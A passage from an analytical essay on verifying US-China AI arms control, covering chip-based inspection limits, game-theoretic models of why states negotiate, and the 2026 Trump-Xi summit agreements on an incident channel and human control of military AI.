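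Sacks's claim about China's intentions is a separate matter. Dodge and Hochberg say that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a slower race would help it catch up. They may be right, but a better chip can't test that. Chinese commentators are also suspicious of Washington. The Associated Press quotes an account linked to Chinese state media as saying that serious talks must wait until the United States shows that its safety rules bind its own companies.

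| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a device withstand a state's engineers? | Technical | Attacks by teams from both states |
| How much do repeated reports reveal? | Technical | Tests that combine the reports with other data |
| Does a limit on operations still limit capability? | Technical, but the answer will change | Regular comparison of new models with the limit |
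| How much doubt is acceptable? | Political | Negotiation, informed by the tests |
| Would the leader agree to be monitored? | Motive | A change in what it expects to gain by racing |
| Would the other side punish a violation? | Motive | Penalties agreed in advance, and a record of using them |

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) similarly separates the technical problem of sharing proof without helping spies from the question of why adversaries negotiate at all. Technical progress can still make a state a little more interested in an agreement by convincing it that its rival couldn't cheat.

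Coe and Vaynman's model is also less encouraging for AI than it first appears, because it treats arming as a cost that both states would save by agreeing. A large training run may produce a commercial model worth billions of dollars, so a limit would cost B something even if A complied perfectly. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman say their model doesn't cover costly restrictions on civilian activity. In the formula, S could be small or even negative, and no amount of monitoring would then produce a deal.

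Daley also argues that if a temporary lead could become permanent and decisive, the leading state would have little reason to warn its rival about a large training run. He therefore calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". The inspection methods may carry over even if the conditions that led states to accept them don't. Trump expressed similar reluctance after meeting Xi Jinping in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

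Daley's proposal is less restrictive than a cap. Each state could go on developing AI but would have to declare its largest training runs. That might appeal to two states if each was unsure of staying ahead and wanted to avoid a surprise.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official American account of the September summit is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In its passage on AI, as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passage does not mention inspections or verification hardware. China's shorter statement, as CBS News describes it, also mentions only a dialogue and a mechanism for communicating about incidents.

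Such a channel can work without any new chips, because each government decides what to report. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Before the next summit, in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Comparing test methods could build useful contacts, but it wouldn't let either country confirm what the other had trained.

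Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a more general statement from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control.

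Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

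Even a written promise of human control over military AI would be hard to verify with the devices proposed for data centers. A chip could attest that its software waits for an officer's approval before an attack, but it couldn't show whether the officer had considered the decision or approved every request without thinking.
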